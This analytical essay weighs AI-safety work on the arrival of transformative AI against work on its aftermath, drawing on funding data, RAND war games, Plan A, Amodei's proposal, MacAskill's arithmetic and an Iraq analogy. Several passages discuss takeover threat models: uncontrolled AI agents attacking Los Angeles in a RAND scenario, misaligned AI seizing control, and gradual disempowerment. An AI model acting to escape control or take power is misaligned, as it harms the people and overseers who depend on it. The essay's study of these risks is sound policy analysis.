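Data on funding are better, because many funders publish their grants. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) from the funding platform Manifund, last updated on 1 November, gives each major funder's donations for 2025 and a forecast for 2026. Its figures add up to about $566 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. These totals are rough because some grants pass through two funders and are counted twice, several forecasts come from job advertisements, and the largest forecast also covers catastrophic risks other than AI. The bulletin also leaves out AI companies' spending on their own safety research.

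It does not divide the money between arrival and aftermath, but it does describe what each funder is interested in. These are the largest funder and five that mention some part of the aftermath:

| Funder | 2025 | Forecast for 2026 | Aftermath work mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion | None |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million | A separate programme on the economy, in preparation |
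| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | A private fund on digital minds |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | The welfare of AI systems |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | Not given | About $10 million | Concentration of power, gradual effects on society |
| Transformative AI Fund | $1.2 million | $4 million | Governance after AGI |

None of the five says how much goes to these subjects, so nobody can work out the aftermath's share. Spending on the arrival is easier to see. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, says it committed $351 million in 2025 to technical safety, security and bringing new people into the field. Some of those people may later study the aftermath. But in September 2026 Coefficient invited founders to start new organisations, with potentially $200 million or more for the biggest, and said it would automatically filter out proposals unrelated to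 catastrophic risks from AI. That filter would probably exclude a proposal on how to pay people who have no wages, though it might let through one on preventing coups.

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, could change this balance more than any other funder in the table. It says it is developing its economic work separately "given the scale of the economic transition". According to Manifund, by November it still had not published a list of the AI resilience grants it said in June it was finalising.

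### The post-AGI workshops

On 14 July 2025, David Duvenaud of the University of Toronto and his colleagues held a workshop on what kind of society could last after AGI. Most speakers assumed that the technology would work and asked who would benefit. The political scientist Morgan MacInnes argued from history that competition between states sometimes pushes them to treat their own citizens badly. Liam Patell of the research centre GovAI replied with a model in which two competing states can reach a stable arrangement that protects their citizens' welfare. Anna Yelizarova of the Windfall Trust discussed where wealth might collect, and Fazl Barez of Oxford discussed which AI abilities would strengthen governments and which would strengthen citizens.

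In *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes*, the organisers report that nobody had proposed an especially plausible course of events in which human interests survive AGI. The best plan still seemed to be "ask AI what to do and hope property rights hold". They wished they had pressed the speakers for more precise hypotheses, even implausible ones, because that would have shown outsiders how undeveloped the subject is.

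According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*, Duvenaud had hoped to make more people realise that there was "basically no plan", but feared the workshop would "make it seem like experts are calmly handling the situation". Washington's working groups on post-war Iraq falsely reassured some officials in a similar way in 2002.

The organisers announced a second workshop, on culture, economics and governance after AGI, for 3 December 2025 in San Diego, alongside NeurIPS, a major AI conference. The listed speakers included staff from Google DeepMind and Anthropic, so people at the companies building the technology take part in these discussions.

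### RAND's Infinite Potential games

RAND, which studied the Iraq planning for the Army, has been running exercises on AI crises since spring 2025. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes sessions in which 10 to 16 people spend two hours on an imagined crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future. They usually play the heads of departments on the National Security Council and advise the president. Halfway through, an expert briefs them on how the crisis has developed, generally for the worse. Notetakers record what the players needed to know, which capabilities they lacked, and what plans they wished somebody had written.

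RAND has reported on several scenarios:

- **Robot Insurgency**, four runs: a cyberattack through vehicles, robots and power systems kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and a week later the government learns that uncontrolled AI agents did it.
- **Two Moonshots**, six runs: China starts a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months, and then an American company asks for government help because it believes it has got there. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, report the results.
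- **Viral Uplift**, ten runs with 119 players: an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, in the exercises described by Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential*.
- **Economic and social disruption**, 26 games over two scenarios, which Sytsma (2026), in *Infinite Potential*, brings together.

RAND calls these "Day After" exercises, but the first three deal with crises during AI's arrival. The economic games deal with the aftermath, and there were more of them than of the other three combined. Sytsma collects what players thought they would need in a period when "social legitimacy, economic stability, and technical control might collapse". He published in November 2026, so it is too early to tell whether anyone in government will use the results.

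Garner would have recognized the players' complaints in the Robot Insurgency runs. They wanted a plan for finding compromised machines and shutting them down, and said the United States had not done the thinking needed to write one. This is the opinion of 50 people, 17 of them current or former officials and 33 of them analysts from RAND and elsewhere. One of the four groups had only one government player among its 12 members, while everyone in another had government experience.

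The format suits a sudden emergency better than a slow change. Players assume that politics and foreign relations are much as they are now unless told otherwise. That is reasonable for the week after a cyberattack, but ten years without wages would change politics too. RAND chose short crises partly because it expects American policy on AGI to develop through specific incidents that require a response. A gradual loss of income or political power might never produce such an incident.

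RAND's *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026), which draws on interviews and five exercises, suggests that employers, unions and charities pay for retraining, give people reliable information about AI, and plan for workers who have to change jobs.

### Proposals from the AI companies

*Economic Policy for AGI* (Jacobs and Imas, 2026), by two economists at Google DeepMind, evaluates eleven policies for managing the disruption from AI. The criteria are each policy's effect on people's welfare, how much control it leaves with citizens, how feasible it is, and whether it would work across different futures. The last test is especially useful because a policy that works only if AI develops as expected is risky. CENTCOM's planners never tested their reliance on the Iraqi police this way.

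OpenAI has published a 13-page blueprint that proposes taxes related to automated labour and a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in the growth AI brings. Among plans of this kind, a universal basic income would give citizens cash, a sovereign wealth fund would hold shares on their behalf, and universal basic capital would give them shares directly. The research group Epoch AI finds that either form of share ownership gives people more control than cash does. A fund that votes its shares under democratic direction might give citizens more influence over companies than separate small holdings would. At the extreme, Epoch AI imagines each citizen owning particular machines fitted with a kill switch.

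Governments would have to adopt all of these policies. The companies have an interest in proposing them, since people are more likely to accept a technology that threatens their jobs if they expect a share of the profits. That is no reason to reject the ideas, but publishing a proposal does not commit a company to paying for it.

### Plan A

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published a much longer plan called *AI 2040*. It is a year-by-year story of what the group thinks governments should do, and the group describes it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the story, superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) would arrive in 2030 without decisive action by the United States and China, but the two governments act and delay it to 2040.

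Politically, the plan centres on a joint regime in which the United States and China control the supply of AI chips, inspect each other's data centres, and raise a shared limit on AI's abilities at the same pace. Other countries may join but would not have much of a vote, so two governments would set the terms of the aftermath for most of the world's people. In return for following the rules, the other countries would get access to the AI systems, data centres on their territory, and a share of the wealth. Scott Alexander, who wrote small parts of the plan, admits in *Introducing Plan A* that including them "isn't strictly necessary" but is "a nice gesture".

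In the plan's scenario, AI becomes able to do most white-collar jobs in the early 2030s, and American voters respond with a "citizen's dividend". It rises from $25,000 per person per year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, after adjustment for falling prices. The plan ties the dividend to the amount of computing power, because most other goods would become so cheap that ordinary prices would be a poor guide. This 64-fold rise in two years would require economic growth faster than any country has ever seen. A supplement on economics defends double-digit and even triple-digit annual growth.

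Growth on that scale could itself start an arms race. If the American economy grew by 150 per cent a year and China's by 100 per cent, America's would grow ninefold relative to China's in ten years. The plan therefore confines the fastest growth to special economic zones that all the governments can monitor.

In the mid-2030s, the two governments stop at AI about as capable as the best human experts and spend some years using it to work on alignment and other problems. Meanwhile, people have to decide what values later systems should have. Alexander expects each country to instil its own values or leave the choice to companies and individuals, after which the systems would bargain over any conflicts. Around 2040, if everyone is very certain that the systems are aligned, governments give them the "sovereignty layer", which includes control of nuclear weapons. Elected and party leaders would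 keep making everyday policy, but an AI system could refuse to let a leader launch a nuclear strike or carry out a coup.

The plan also covers space, down to the kind of auction that would decide who gets which galaxies. This material was moved out of the main text for fear that it would put off policymakers in Washington. In 2002, officials avoided work on post-war Iraq because they feared looking as if they opposed the war or had already decided on it. People who plan for the distant aftermath of transformative AI risk looking foolish, and that risk can also keep a subject off the agenda.

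### Amodei's proposal to pace the frontier

On 30 November 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law for the companies that build the most powerful models. It has five principles: compulsory risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that builds its own successors, and government control over the pace of development. The newsletter writer Parekh (2026) writes in *AI* that Anthropic already applies a 14-day version of the speed limit.

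Amodei opposes stopping altogether because he thinks a pause is infeasible, would sacrifice great benefits, and could let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. He believes careful companies can build it safely but need to slow down "at this most treacherous stretch of the journey". In an earlier essay that autumn, he also called for coordinating with China on safety while keeping American controls on chip exports.

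The proposal's prospects are uncertain. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that it was poorly received outside Anthropic. But Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, and Stanton (2026) writes in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that their leaders have joined calls for a bill, though President Trump might resist it.

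All five principles concern the arrival of transformative AI. A law on dangerous models can reasonably leave out matters such as pensions, and a slower arrival would also give people more time to prepare for the aftermath. However, the proposal does not make anyone responsible for using that time to prepare.

### Four questions from Iraq

The planning for Iraq failed in ways that suggest four questions for any plan of this kind. These are the answers for Plan A, Amodei's proposal and RAND's economic games:

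| Question | Plan A | Amodei's proposal | RAND's economic games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have the planners written down their assumptions, with alternatives? | Largely, though least well on politics | In part | In part, over two scenarios |
| Does a named body with authority own the aftermath? | Only in the story | No | No |
| Does that body have its own resources? | Only in the story, from AI-driven growth | No such body | No such body |
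| Can the planners change the plan for the event? | Only in the story | Yes, at one company | No |

Plan A does best on assumptions. It explains them in more than a dozen supplements, and corrections were still appearing in late September, according to the company blog Timewell (2026). In a podcast interview introduced by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo also discusses the most likely alternatives to the plan, both good and disastrous. CENTCOM's planners also wrote down their assumptions, but gave no alternatives.

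The story is weakest on politics, because it assumes America makes only good decisions while every other country acts in its own interest. One reader objected in a comment on the AI Futures Project's announcement that the story requires politicians to accept the AI safety community's view of the world by 2028, and that it leaves out the possibility of a government taking over the AI companies. The authors admit that they assumed a wise America. But CENTCOM was just as open about assuming a credible provisional government in Iraq, and it also relied on others to supply one.

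Amodei states his main assumption, that people can build AI safely, and adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". That is an alternative plan of sorts, though he does not say there what evidence would change his mind. RAND's games are designed to reveal what planners don't know, so they are a good way to find assumptions, but they do not supply an alternative plan.

All three fail to settle who would be responsible for the aftermath. Plan A assigns it to a Chinese-American regime that does not exist. RAND can recommend someone to take responsibility but cannot appoint them, and its players only role-play the National Security Council. The economic proposals from Google DeepMind and OpenAI have the same gap, because the companies are bringing about transformative AI and expect governments to deal with the results. Soldiers and civilians divided the work in much the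 same way before the invasion of Iraq.

Plan A relies on growth that AI has not yet produced to pay for the aftermath. The NSC's working group on Iraq likewise expected oil money to cover most of the rebuilding. The comparison is a little harsh, since Plan A's economic model is published and anyone can check it. But if many people lose their jobs before the growth arrives, a government will need another source of money to support them and an office that can pay it out. A public wealth fund that bought shares early would provide some protection against that shortfall.

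The research depends on a small group of donors. Smith and colleagues list Good Ventures, Longview and the investor Jaan Tallinn among the donors who support RAND's work, and all three also appear in Manifund's bulletin as major funders of AI safety. The two kinds of work therefore compete for some of the same grants.

The answers to the last question differ most. To improve the aftermath, Plan A would delay superintelligence for ten years and limit where the economy may grow fastest, but the paper carries no authority to do either. Amodei has some power over the arrival because he runs a company that builds these systems, and he has already slowed part of its work. However, none of his five principles makes the length of a delay depend on whether governments are ready for the consequences. Before the invasion of Iraq, relief planners could get a hospital added to the list of places that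 aircraft must not hit, but people who study lost wages or AI-enabled coups have no comparable way to hold back a model.

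## Whether AI preparation gives too much weight to the arrival

Most of the identifiable people and money in AI safety go to the arrival of transformative AI, but that alone does not show that the aftermath gets too little. Concentrating on the arrival is right if failure there would ruin everything that follows and success would produce AI systems able to deal with the rest. Many people who expect very powerful AI believe both. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) calls this the "all or nothing" view and argues against it. William MacAskill, a philosopher at Oxford, also works at Forethought, which has an interest in the answer because it studies the problems he says people neglect.

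### A century of change in ten years

MacAskill and Moorhouse note that the world's research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year. In 2025 they estimated that the total thinking done by AI systems was growing more than 500 times as fast as the human total. This makes little difference while AI does a small share of research, but once its share is comparable to the human one, total effort will grow at closer to AI's pace. They conclude that AI would probably bring a hundred years of technological progress in less than ten.

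"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" imagines that everything people invented and discovered between 1925 and 2025 had arrived by 1935. In this compressed history, the first atomic bomb falls on Hiroshima three months after the Manhattan Project begins, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum in the Cuban Missile Crisis. If people also thought and governed ten times faster, the same history would happen sooner. But human brains and parliamentary timetables would not speed up much, so the effect would be more like living through the century while awake for an hour and forty minutes a day.

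In such a decade, governments would have to decide how to control new weapons, whether AI systems deserve legal rights, and who owns resources in space, and many of these decisions would be hard to reverse. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that some problems can be left to AI that is both aligned and far more intelligent than people. Searching by hand for new drugs has limited value if AI will soon do it much faster, and they would mostly leave nanotechnology until later too. But they give several reasons why other problems can't wait.

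Some problems will arrive before the AI that could solve them. For example, a small group might use moderately capable AI to take over a government or a company. The group would then own the more capable systems that came later, so nobody else could use them to restore the balance of power. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this danger earlier than a takeover by AI itself, because it is easier for AI to help people who already have some power than to gain power from nothing.

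The chance to influence other problems comes well before the problems themselves. Countries are already setting rules for autonomous weapons. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect major new agreements on outer space by about 2027, and the last important space treaty has been in force for nearly 60 years. Negotiating a treaty or building an institution takes years, even with excellent advice. Terms of office also last years, so well before superintelligence exists, voters and company boards may choose the people who will control it.

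A bargain may also be possible only while nobody knows who will win. Suppose the United States and China each have some chance of reaching superintelligence first. Either might prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of the resulting wealth and power to a 20 per cent chance of all of it, so both could gain by agreeing in advance to share. After one country has won, it has no reason to offer the other anything. For this argument to work, the agreement must still bind the winner when it is far stronger than everyone else. The argument from slow institutions is more convincing because it requires only that parliaments and treaties stay about as slow as they are.

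### Losing influence to AI that does as it is told

People could also lose control of the future if AI improved slowly. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this could happen without any AI system plotting against anyone, and that aligning each system with its designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent it. David Duvenaud, a co-author, ran the first post-AGI workshop later that year.

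Economies, governments and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. These systems also depend on people to function. In the United States, about 60 per cent of national output goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent. Companies make what people want because people have wages to spend. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which has given them a reason to educate their citizens and listen to them. Even harmful ideologies have needed living followers, which limited the damage they could do.

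If AI does most of the work, this dependence disappears. The deliberate controls also weaken, because a strike can't threaten an employer with no human workers. This can happen without anyone wanting it, because a company that insists on human oversight of every decision loses business to a rival that does not, even though both companies' AI systems do exactly what their owners ask. Successful companies can then use their wealth to influence politics and public opinion, which makes the trend harder to stop.

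Kulveit and colleagues write that people might grow richer while their share of economic decisions shrinks towards zero. In a worse outcome, AI businesses might outbid people for land and energy until many could no longer afford to live.

This is a serious argument against treating alignment as the whole task, but it may exaggerate how much governments' behaviour depends on needing their citizens' labour. Governments that rely on oil revenue need relatively little from their people, and many of them are autocracies. But Norway has stayed democratic, probably because its institutions were strong before it found oil. Even Norway needs Norwegians to run it, so no country has yet shown how a government behaves when it doesn't need its citizens' labour at all.

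Later papers question other parts of the argument. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) proposes that humanity could keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI systems. If so, people could sometimes hand over many decisions without losing anything important. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment, though they do not involve a sudden takeover, still assume uninterrupted AI progress.

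Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. The lack of a plan could mean that the problem needs far more attention, or that extra attention would achieve little.

### The "Better Futures" arithmetic

MacAskill has tried to compare the two kinds of work in numbers. Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* treats the value of the future as the product of survival and flourishing. Survival is the chance of avoiding a catastrophe this century that leaves the future almost worthless, such as extinction or a takeover by AI with worthless aims. Flourishing is how good the future would be if people survive, as a share of the best future they could feasibly reach. Survival roughly matches the arrival and flourishing the aftermath, although survival also covers other dangers, such as an engineered pandemic.

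Suppose that humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving, and that the expected value of the future if it survives is 10 per cent of the best possible, which MacAskill says is close to his own view. The overall expected value of the future is then 0.8 × 0.1, or 8 per cent of the best possible.

- If people made survival certain, the value would rise to 1 × 0.1, or 10 per cent. The gain is 2 percentage points.
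- If they instead made the future as good as possible whenever they survived, it would rise to 0.8 × 1, or 80 per cent. The gain is 72 points, which is 36 times as much.

On these numbers, raising flourishing from 10 to just 12.5 per cent would be worth as much as removing every threat to survival.

Call survival S and flourishing F. Making survival certain gains F × (1 − S), and perfecting the future gains S × (1 − F). Perfecting the future therefore gains more whenever S is larger than F, and less whenever F is larger.

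| Survival | Flourishing | Gain from certain survival | Gain from a perfect future | Ratio | Whose inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 0.01 points | 98 points | 9,801 | MacAskill's upper case |
| 80% | 10% | 2 points | 72 points | 36 | MacAskill's main example |
| 65% | 50% | 17.5 points | 32.5 points | 1.9 | MacAskill's lower case |
| 10% | 10% | 9 points | 9 points | 1 | Someone who expects a catastrophe |
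| 80% | 90% | 18 points | 8 points | 0.4 | Someone who thinks a good future is likely to be nearly as good as possible |

The ratio ranges from almost 10,000 to less than one across estimates that intelligent people hold, so the result depends almost entirely on which estimates one starts with.

### If the arrival fails

The first argument for concentrating on the arrival is that later plans depend on how it goes. If a misaligned AI takes control, plans for sharing wealth or protecting parliaments will be useless.

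MacAskill's calculation already allows for this. Work on the aftermath has value only if people survive the arrival, so an 80 per cent chance of survival reduces its value by only a fifth, while a 10 per cent chance reduces it by nine-tenths. In *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, a summary of his essays, MacAskill concedes that the argument fails for anyone who thinks catastrophe very likely. In *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (Tremlett, 2025), an online debate, for example, the campaigner Greg Colbourn put the chance of misaligned AI wiping out life on Earth this century at about 90 per cent, unless governments enforce a worldwide ban on developing superintelligence. Combined with MacAskill's 10 per cent for flourishing, Colbourn's estimate makes the problems of survival and flourishing equal in scale.

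Most published estimates are much more hopeful. MacAskill cites two estimates of the chance of human extinction, about 4 per cent from the prediction site Metaculus and 1 per cent from a survey of people with good forecasting records. The philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of any existential catastrophe this century, which includes more than extinction, at 16 per cent. These estimates are informed opinions, since none of them rests on past cases. But if they are even roughly right, the danger of a failed arrival is a reason to work hard on the arrival, but not to neglect what follows.

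### How good is a good future?

The estimate of 10 per cent for flourishing is odder than the estimate of survival, because it depends on ethics as much as on what will happen. During the online debate, MacAskill described a future in which a large, happy population lives almost entirely as it likes, with war over and nature restored. These people never leave the solar system, though they could have reached about 10²² stars. On a view that adds up happiness, their civilisation achieves less than one part in 10²² of what was possible.

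MacAskill finds that hard to believe, and so would most people. If value levels off once a civilisation is large and happy, the same future might be worth 90 per cent of the best possible. Survival would then be the bigger problem, as in the last row of the table. But MacAskill says the idea that value levels off has serious difficulties of its own. A government could not settle this question before dividing a research budget, and it shouldn't have to. It can see, without knowing whether value levels off, that mass poverty or dictatorship after a successful arrival would be terrible.

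There is another argument for placing less value on working on survival, and it applies whatever ethical view one holds. In *The Basic Case for Better Futures*, a supplement written with Phil Trammell, MacAskill (2026) imagines that the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run.

| | Well run | Badly run |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of catastrophe | 2% | 38% |
| Flourishing if people survive | 19% | 1% |

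The averages are a 20 per cent risk and 10 per cent flourishing, as before. Suppose that someone prevents a catastrophe. This is 19 times as likely to have happened in the badly run world, so the rescuer should be 95 per cent sure of living there. The expected flourishing of the world they saved is only 1.9 per cent, about a fifth of the average. The numbers are invented, but the reasoning applies to AI, because a government that only just avoids losing control of its AI systems is probably also unprepared for the years that follow.

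### Where the next hour of work helps most

Working on an enormous problem can still be a poor use of someone's time. MacAskill's ratio of 36 compares completely solving one problem with completely solving another, but nobody can do either. A more useful comparison would also include how many people already work on each problem and how much difference one more person would make.

MacAskill guesses that flourishing is 10 to 100 times more neglected than survival, and that work on it is 10 to 100 times less likely to succeed. He thinks these roughly cancel out. He also guesses that the scale of the problem is about 100 times that of survival. Taken literally, this would make another hour on flourishing about 100 times as valuable, but he concludes only that the two are at least comparable. He is right to be cautious, since each guess could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, and for the same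 reason the large ratios should not be relied on heavily. *The case for trying to make good futures better* goes further and says that extra effort should go to flourishing.

MacAskill expects flourishing to stay neglected because people badly want to survive. American officials value preventing one death at around $10 million when they assess regulations. By that measure, Americans should be willing to pay more than $1 trillion to make a catastrophe that would kill them all a tenth of a percentage point less likely. Toby Tremlett, who organised the debate, replied that officials designed the figure for much smaller choices. Still, frightened voters would plausibly demand safer AI long before they demanded fair rules for space.

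That applies less well to the nearer parts of the aftermath. Voters already care about jobs and dictatorship, so they may demand action on both without prompting from philosophers. MacAskill acknowledges that people want to avoid authoritarian rule, but says very few are working on specific dangers such as military coups that use AI.

There are good reasons to expect slower progress on the aftermath. An AI company can improve its alignment research alone, whereas rights for AI systems or rules for space would need legislation and often international agreement. New fields also take years to produce anything useful, and MacAskill says that such neglected work looks comparatively better if AGI is at least three years away. In Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal, superintelligence arrives in 2030 unless governments act, which would leave little more than three years. But MacAskill remembers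 thinking that work on AI takeover was hopeless too, and early researchers went on to find approaches and found organisations. Dozens of groups now work on it.

*We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research* (2026) also describes the aftermath as dangerous but argues that studying it directly is unlikely to help. The problems it lists include gradual disempowerment, permanent mass unemployment and the treatment of AI systems. It compares them to philosophical questions that have seen little progress in 300 years and predicts little more in the next ten. Solving one or two would not be enough, since getting even one wrong could be disastrous. The essay compares four other approaches and favors a pause in AI development, but expresses doubt that anyone can achieve one.

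A pause would delay the arrival for the sake of the aftermath, so the choice between them is not clear-cut. The pause would be wasted if nobody used the time, a risk the essay acknowledges. The essay is also too pessimistic about research, because its standard for research is a complete solution. A government can decide, for example, which office will pay people who have lost their wages without a finished theory of justice.

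### Waiting for better advisers

The most practical argument for deferral comes from *Which questions can't we punt?* (2026), an essay about how researchers should choose their subjects. There are more questions about AI than people to answer them. At some point, AI will make the world's capacity for this research 100 times larger, and the essay's guess is that this is about five years away, with a range of 18 months to 15 years. If a question will receive 100 times as much work before anyone needs the answer, a researcher who studies it today adds almost nothing. The essay therefore recommends starting with decisions that people must make before research capacity grows.

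It and MacAskill and Moorhouse's paper agree about the principle and differ on how much to postpone.

| Subject | *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* | *Which questions can't we punt?* |
|---|---|---|
| Seizing power with AI | Act now, because the danger comes early | Study coups that are possible soon; leave those that need much stronger AI |
| Rights and welfare of AI systems | Start designing rules now, because early laws set precedents | Postpone most of it, but look for early choices that would be hard to undo |
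| Space | Start now, because rules may soon be fixed for decades | Postpone most of it, apart from basic concepts and building support |

The essay would also postpone much of the work on aligning superintelligence, which is part of preparing for the arrival. It recommends studying alignment for the weaker systems that will come first. Its case for deferral therefore favors early problems over late ones, and some early problems belong to the aftermath. For example, the essay argues that people must find out in advance which of society's checks and balances will stop working when AI has a large role in government.

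A reader of the essay worked out how much deferral should reduce the value of present work. If there is a 50 per cent chance that AI will do the job in time, an hour spent on it today is worth about half as much, and at 90 per cent about a tenth. Some subjects are more than ten times as important as others, so a few late problems would still deserve attention. The reader doubted that anyone could often be more than 90 per cent confident, because AI might become good at engineering long before it was good at philosophy, or the people who needed its advice might not have access to it. The reply was that progress could be fast enough to make a few questions easy in time.

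This argument applies to research, which is almost entirely thinking. Another reader pointed out that other kinds of preparation, such as building defences against disease, have delays that faster thinking does not remove. AI could draft an unemployment law in a minute, but a parliament would still have to pass it, and an office would need staff and records before it could pay anyone.

Another question is who ought to decide. *What would adults in the room know about AI risk?* separates questions that AI can answer safely and well from questions that people ought to answer for themselves, and raises concerns about mistakes in both directions. How to share wealth seems to be at least partly the second kind of question. An adviser can explain what each option would do, but citizens may reasonably want to choose for themselves.

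### Planning for a future that nobody can describe

Deferral is more attractive if present forecasts are bad. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that someone in 1925 who tried hard to predict the next century would have missed many of its main problems. They add that AI could lead to discoveries that change or even overturn how people think about the other challenges on their list.

Andreas Mogensen, another Oxford philosopher, raised a related doubt in the online debate. Extinction is permanent, he argued, but changes to values and institutions may fade over the centuries, so careful planning today may make no lasting difference. MacAskill answered that some changes could become permanent. AI might enforce a constitution indefinitely or keep a dictator alive, and settlers in space might be able to defend a star system against any attacker. He thought a permanent change of this kind was quite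 a bit more likely this century than extinction. Mogensen's instinct was that extinction was at least as likely, though he said he had not thought about it much. Neither offered evidence that could settle the question.

Even if an effect lasts, planners may not know whether it will be good. A law that gives AI systems rights might protect billions of beings that can suffer but, as a reader of MacAskill's summary objected, it might also leave humans a small minority with little influence. Preventing extinction seems more clearly good, although another reader thought that even survival could be bad if the future contained enough suffering.

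These are good reasons not to write a detailed constitution for the year 2100, but they don't rule out preparation that would be useful in many different futures. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend tools that check claims and make forecasts, secure ways for governments to use AI, and wide access to good advice. They also suggest training people before a crisis. Allied planners misjudged how long they would stay in Germany and Japan, but trained staff and large forces let them adapt.

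Problems nearer in time are also easier to plan for. It is almost impossible to foresee how people will divide up galaxies, but officials can already examine the budgets and laws that would affect how a government funds itself if revenue from wage taxes fell by half.

### An arrival without a date

There may be no single moment that separates the arrival from the aftermath, though all these arguments assume that people can tell them apart. In *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy*, Leicht expects the path from AGI to superintelligence to take years, because companies will need time to put AGI to use, build computing power and perhaps find new technical methods. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, Toby Ord argued that AI research done by AI will probably cause a temporary acceleration rather than an explosion. He still recommends a mix of work that would be useful if AGI arrived next year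 or after 2040.

AI's share of its own development shows how unclear the boundary is. Amodei says that AI now writes most of the code at the leading companies. If that marks the start of the arrival, it has already begun. But research also involves choosing what to test and judging the results. Someone who waits for AI to do all of this will place the arrival later, and by then several of the problems of the aftermath may be well advanced.

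Employment is an equally poor signal. *Preparing despite uncertainty* argues that AI short of superintelligence is already creating some of the pressures on MacAskill and Moorhouse's list. But employment levels may be little help in predicting what comes next. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model in which AI gradually takes over every task. Wages rise at first, because AI makes the remaining human work more productive, and then collapse before automation is complete. In such an economy, jobs and pay could look healthy a few years before a disaster. A fall in hiring would not prove that the disaster had started either, since employers hire less for many reasons.

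People might also lose influence before they lose their jobs. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, predicts that human workers will compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with AI alone. If those teams are more efficient, they could take over important parts of the economy and culture even if their work reflects human values less well. Employment statistics would not reveal the problem, because the people on those teams would still have jobs.

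If AI arrives gradually, governments could try policies on a small scale and correct what fails, so they would need less foresight than they would in MacAskill and Moorhouse's crowded decade. But they would have to deal with the arrival and the aftermath at the same time. There would also be no obvious day on which to transfer responsibility, staff or money, so the transfer would be easier to put off. Even in Iraq, where everybody could see that Baghdad had fallen on 9 April 2003, the authorities in Washington took weeks to settle who would govern.

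### Where Iraq is a useful comparison

The main lesson from Iraq is that people can neglect a problem they have already studied. Exiles, soldiers and officials warned of disorder before the invasion, but none of them controlled the troops or the money. A growing number of papers on life after AGI would therefore be weak evidence of readiness, just as the Future of Iraq Project's 13 volumes were.

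The comparison also gives a reason to be careful about leaving the problems of the aftermath to aligned AI. Assuming that AI will solve them removes work from a plan, as CENTCOM's assumption about the Iraqi police did. When the police were no help, planners had nobody else to send. The assumption about AI may well be true, but nobody can fully test it until those systems exist. Anyone who relies on it should also say what will happen if good advice comes late, if one company controls it, or if politicians ignore it.

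We can't learn from Iraq how to divide money and effort between preparing for the arrival of transformative AI and preparing for its aftermath. The war's planners had the occupations of Germany, Japan, Panama, Haiti, Bosnia and Kosovo to learn from, and CENTCOM had a draft of the Haiti checklist. But nobody has lived through the arrival of AI more capable than people, and the nearest comparison, the industrial revolution, took generations.

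Victory in Iraq was never in much doubt, although American commanders had good reason to fear chemical weapons and a long fight for Baghdad. In terms of MacAskill's calculation, the chance of survival (here, victory) was close to 100 per cent and the value of what would follow was very uncertain, so extra effort on the aftermath could achieve far more than extra effort on the invasion. With AI, serious people's estimates of the chance of survival range from about 10 to 99 per cent. If the lower estimates are correct, a division of effort that was plainly wrong in 2003 could be right for AI.

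Failure at the arrival could also be harder to reverse with AI than it would have been in Iraq. If the invasion had stalled, the United States could have sent reinforcements or withdrawn, but a misaligned superintelligence might leave no chance to try again. But some mistakes in the aftermath could be just as permanent, such as allowing a dictatorship that AI keeps in power, so the risk of permanent failure does not always favour work on the arrival.

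Iraq is also a single case that people remember because its aftermath went badly. Cases in which a government prepared carefully for peace and then lost the war would support the opposite conclusion, but a discussion of neglected aftermaths would usually leave them out.

Some of the work Iraq's planners neglected would have diverted few resources from the invasion. CFLCC's staff could have finished a list of buildings to guard without moving any combat units. Preparation for AI includes similar tasks, such as deciding which department would pay people who lost their wages, or checking that a country's laws would allow that department to make the payments. Someone who thinks alignment should receive most of the money can still want officials to do these things now.
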